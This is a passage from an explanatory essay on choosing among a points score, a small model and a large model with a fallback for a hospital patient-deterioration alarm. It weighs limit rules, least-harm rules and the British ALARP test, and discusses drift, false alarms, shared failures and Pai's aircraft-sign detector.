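The large model is the best detector, but it is out of service for more than five weeks a year, so on its own it misses slightly more cases than the small one. It would match the small model if it were available about 91 percent of the time (0.772/0.85), and at 95 percent it would miss about 193 cases. With the points score as a fallback, the large model needs to be available only 49 percent of the time to match the small one.

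If the designs become more complex from top to bottom, the limit rule gives these results:

| Limit on misses per 1,000 | Design selected | Extra misses compared with the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | Points score | 138 |
| 250 | Small model | 62 |
| 200 | Large model with fallback | 0 |
| 150 | None | – |

A limit of 310 would mean accepting about 138 more misses than the combined design, although it sounds as reasonable as a limit of 250. The table leaves out a fifth option, using the small model as the fallback. That would reduce the misses to about 158, but the hospitals would have to maintain two learned models to catch seven or eight more patients.

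### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law takes a position between the two rules. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949 in a case against the National Coal Board. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, summarises the test in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its inspectors. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For example, it would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

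If a measure costs ΔK and prevents ΔH deaths, and v is the value placed on preventing one death, the employer may refuse the measure only if

$$\Delta K > g \times v \times \Delta H$$

where g is the disproportion factor. Setting g to 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit test. As g grows, the test approaches the least-harm rule. If g were zero, employers could stop at the legal limit and choose the cheapest design that met it, which is close to the limit rule.

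There is no official formula for g, but HSE lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors used: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Suppose that one missed case in 50 leads to a death that an alarm would have prevented, and that the hospitals already use the small model. The combined design would catch 62 more cases a year and prevent about 1.25 deaths. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guidance note HSE has since withdrawn, valued a prevented death at about £1 million. If the combined design costs £2 million a year more than the small model, the extra cost is 1.6 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the design, but if the cost had to exceed twice the benefit to justify rejecting it, the hospitals would have to adopt it. The same note told inspectors that the law ruled out accepting a less protective option because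 it was significantly cheaper.

HSE also uses fixed limits. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death is normally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people will tolerate a risk only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

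With the invented death rate, missed alarms would kill about 6 patients in 100,000 a year under the points score and 3 under the combined design. All four designs would meet the public limit of 10 in 100,000, and none would come near one in a million. These limits were not written for hospital patients, but they show that a fixed limit may do little to help a designer choose, and HSE itself says its limits "rarely bite".

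The test is also disputed. Nail (2025), a lawyer writing about a review of British nuclear regulation, points out that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government said it would define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some related clarifications of risk were already more than 90 days late.

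### Drift, false alarms and shared failures

HSE advises companies to vary the assumptions in such calculations, particularly if they use the results to argue against a safety measure. Some assumptions about the patient alarm matter much more than others.

If the large model drifts and catches two percentage points fewer cases each year while the small model stays the same, the combined design keeps its lead for about three and a half years, until the large model's catch rate falls to about 78 percent. The fallback doesn't help with drift, because it takes over only when the large model stops working, and a drifting model still produces scores.

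The assumption of equal false alarms is more fragile. Suppose the small model and the points score wrongly flag 5 percent of the 99,000 patients who don't deteriorate, but the large model wrongly flags 8 percent. The combined design would then raise about 2,700 more false alarms a year than the small model, or about 44 for each extra case it catches. A ward might accept that if a nurse can check each alarm in two minutes, but not if each one calls out an emergency team. If the extra alarms led nurses to ignore more than about 7.5 percent of the genuine ones, the combined design would lose all of its advantage.

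The large model and the fallback may also fail at the same time. The fallback, a points score, is out of service only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if all of that fell during the large model's outages, the combined design would miss only about three more cases. But if the score ran on the same network as the large model and went down with it every time, the hospitals would be back to 235 misses.

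Outages may also be more likely when more patients are deteriorating. If outages take up 10 percent of the year but include 20 percent of the deteriorations, perhaps because the network fails more often when the wards are full, the large model alone misses 320 cases, which is more than the points score misses. The combined design misses about 181.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the large model and the score miss the same patients, because only one of them is in use at a time. This would matter if the hospitals ran both and responded to an alert from either. While both were working, they would miss 4.5 percent of cases if their errors were independent, but 15 percent if the score caught nobody that the model missed. Running both would also produce more false alarms.

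### From a safety target to a test score

Designers often have a safety target for the whole system but test results only for the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects the two for a warning system on a taxiing aircraft. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in case the pilots, who remain the main safeguard, miss one. Under the safety assessment, the network and its software may miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

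The network examines 12 images in the time available, and a simple rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of missing it in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

With p at 0.1, this comes to about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the target. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be adequate, although this isn't obvious from the system's target.

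This result depends heavily on the assumption that misses in different images are independent. Successive images are very similar, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. If the network always detected a sign in all 12 images or in none, missing one image in ten would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai uses the assumption only to set requirements and says that engineers must verify the system on realistic, correlated images. By the earlier testing formula, they would need about 23,000 approaches to a sign without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that the system meets its target. Pai's requirements also leave out false alarms, which makes them too lenient.

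A patient alarm has much the same problem. It may check a patient every 15 minutes, but the 24 checks in six hours are not independent chances to notice trouble. Hospitals should therefore count the patients it misses rather than the readings.

An average can also hide the conditions in which a model fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector that found 65 percent of the people in photographs taken from cars. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. Their method starts with a weak assumption that success and failure are equally likely, and estimates a detection rate of 25 percent in those conditions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 43 percent.

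Herd and colleagues estimate a detector's performance separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and update the estimates as new results arrive. They average the estimates, weighting each by how common its conditions are, so a designer can adapt the average to a new site by changing the weights. If a fifth of the people a car met were in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found about a quarter of them and 65 percent of the others, it would find 57 percent overall. When the conditions are uncertain, the method divides each result among the possible conditions according to how likely they are. Mistakes about the conditions still distort the estimates. When the researchers wrongly assigned clear-weather results to foggy scenes, the detector looked better in fog than it was.

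### A procedure for choosing

A designer can't settle the choice by calculation alone, but following a fixed series of steps makes it harder to favour an option in advance. The procedure below uses the patient alarm as its example, though it would suit most protective systems.

1. State the purpose as harm avoided, for example "fewer patients die or need intensive care because staff noticed too late". Set the limit before anyone sees the test results. This step needs records of what happened to patients after missed, late and false alarms.

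2. Run the simplest baseline, which is often the score or threshold already in use. It is most likely to be good enough when the outcome is noisy or a few readings contain most of the information. The evidence is a comparison on the same past patients, with the same inputs available to every candidate.

3. Measure the candidates on local cases. They can run in the background, where staff do not see their alarms, so that a bad model harms nobody. With 200 deteriorations, a measured catch rate of 78 percent could really be anything from about 72 to 84 percent. That is enough to reject a poor model, but often not enough to choose between two good ones. The results should be split by ward, shift and type of patient.

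4. Count outages and upkeep. The hospitals need logs of past failures, including their own network's, and a realistic estimate of how long repairs take. They also need the names of the people who will recalibrate the model and the cost of their time. A supplier's promise of 99.9 percent availability covers only the supplier's part of the system.

5. Test a combined design. A guard or a fallback may catch more cases than any single component, as it does in the example. Staff should switch off the main model without warning during a supervised drill and see whether the score takes over and whether nurses still respond to it.

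6. Set the date or event that reopens the choice. A yearly review is a reasonable default. A new patient monitor, a supplier's update or a change in the kinds of patients admitted should prompt one sooner, as should a catch rate below 78 percent for the large model. HSE expects employers to review new safety measures from time to time, but accepts that it may not be reasonable to bring old equipment up to modern standards.

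People will be most tempted to skip step 3, because collecting 200 local cases may take months, or years at a small hospital. Pooling results with similar hospitals helps, provided somebody checks whether the model behaves differently at each one.

### Complexity has no agreed measure

The limit rule requires the designer to rank the options by complexity, and people disagree about how to do that. Suppose the limit is 250 misses, and the small model and the remote large model both meet it with almost the same number of misses. If complexity means the equipment and software that a hospital must maintain, the large model may be simpler, since a short program can send it the readings. If complexity means how hard the component is to inspect, the small model is far simpler. The hospital would also have very different suppliers and repairs to manage depending on which model it used.

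The objection is serious for the limit rule, but much less so for the least-harm rule or the British duty, which don't need a measure of complexity. Designers can instead count the extra outages, staff time, testing and repair time that complexity causes. They can also compare cautious estimates of how many cases each model catches. If the large model caught 85 percent of only 50 local cases, its true rate could be as low as about 75 percent. If the small model caught 78 percent of 2,000, its true rate is unlikely to be below 76 percent. The small model would be the cautious choice, but only because the hospital has tested it on more cases.

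These figures leave out some of the value of simplicity. A few thousand test cases will probably not reveal a fault that appears once in a million cases, but an engineer reading a short rule may spot it. When two designs do about equally well in testing, that is a good reason to prefer the one that somebody can check completely.

### A designer can define the purpose to suit the device

A designer can make almost any option, simple or complex, adequate by writing it into the purpose. If the purpose is "to warn staff when a patient's score reaches 7", the points score achieves it perfectly whenever it is working, and a large model could only match it. A hospital that wants an alarm "that understands the doctors' notes" has already ruled out the points score, much as the generator operator in the official guidance ruled out options without AI by asking for an "AI-powered" solution.

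Stating the purpose in terms of harm to people prevents the crudest versions of this trick, since a score of 7 does not in itself make a patient better off. It also helps if someone other than the designer or supplier sets the purpose and the limit. For the hospitals, that might be a committee of nurses, doctors and former patients. They would still have to decide whether a late alarm counts as a miss, how many false alarms are worth one life, and whose harm to include. Changing whose harm is included can change the result even if the limit stays the same. For example, if the figures cover only patients connected to a monitor, a ward with no monitors will show no missed cases.
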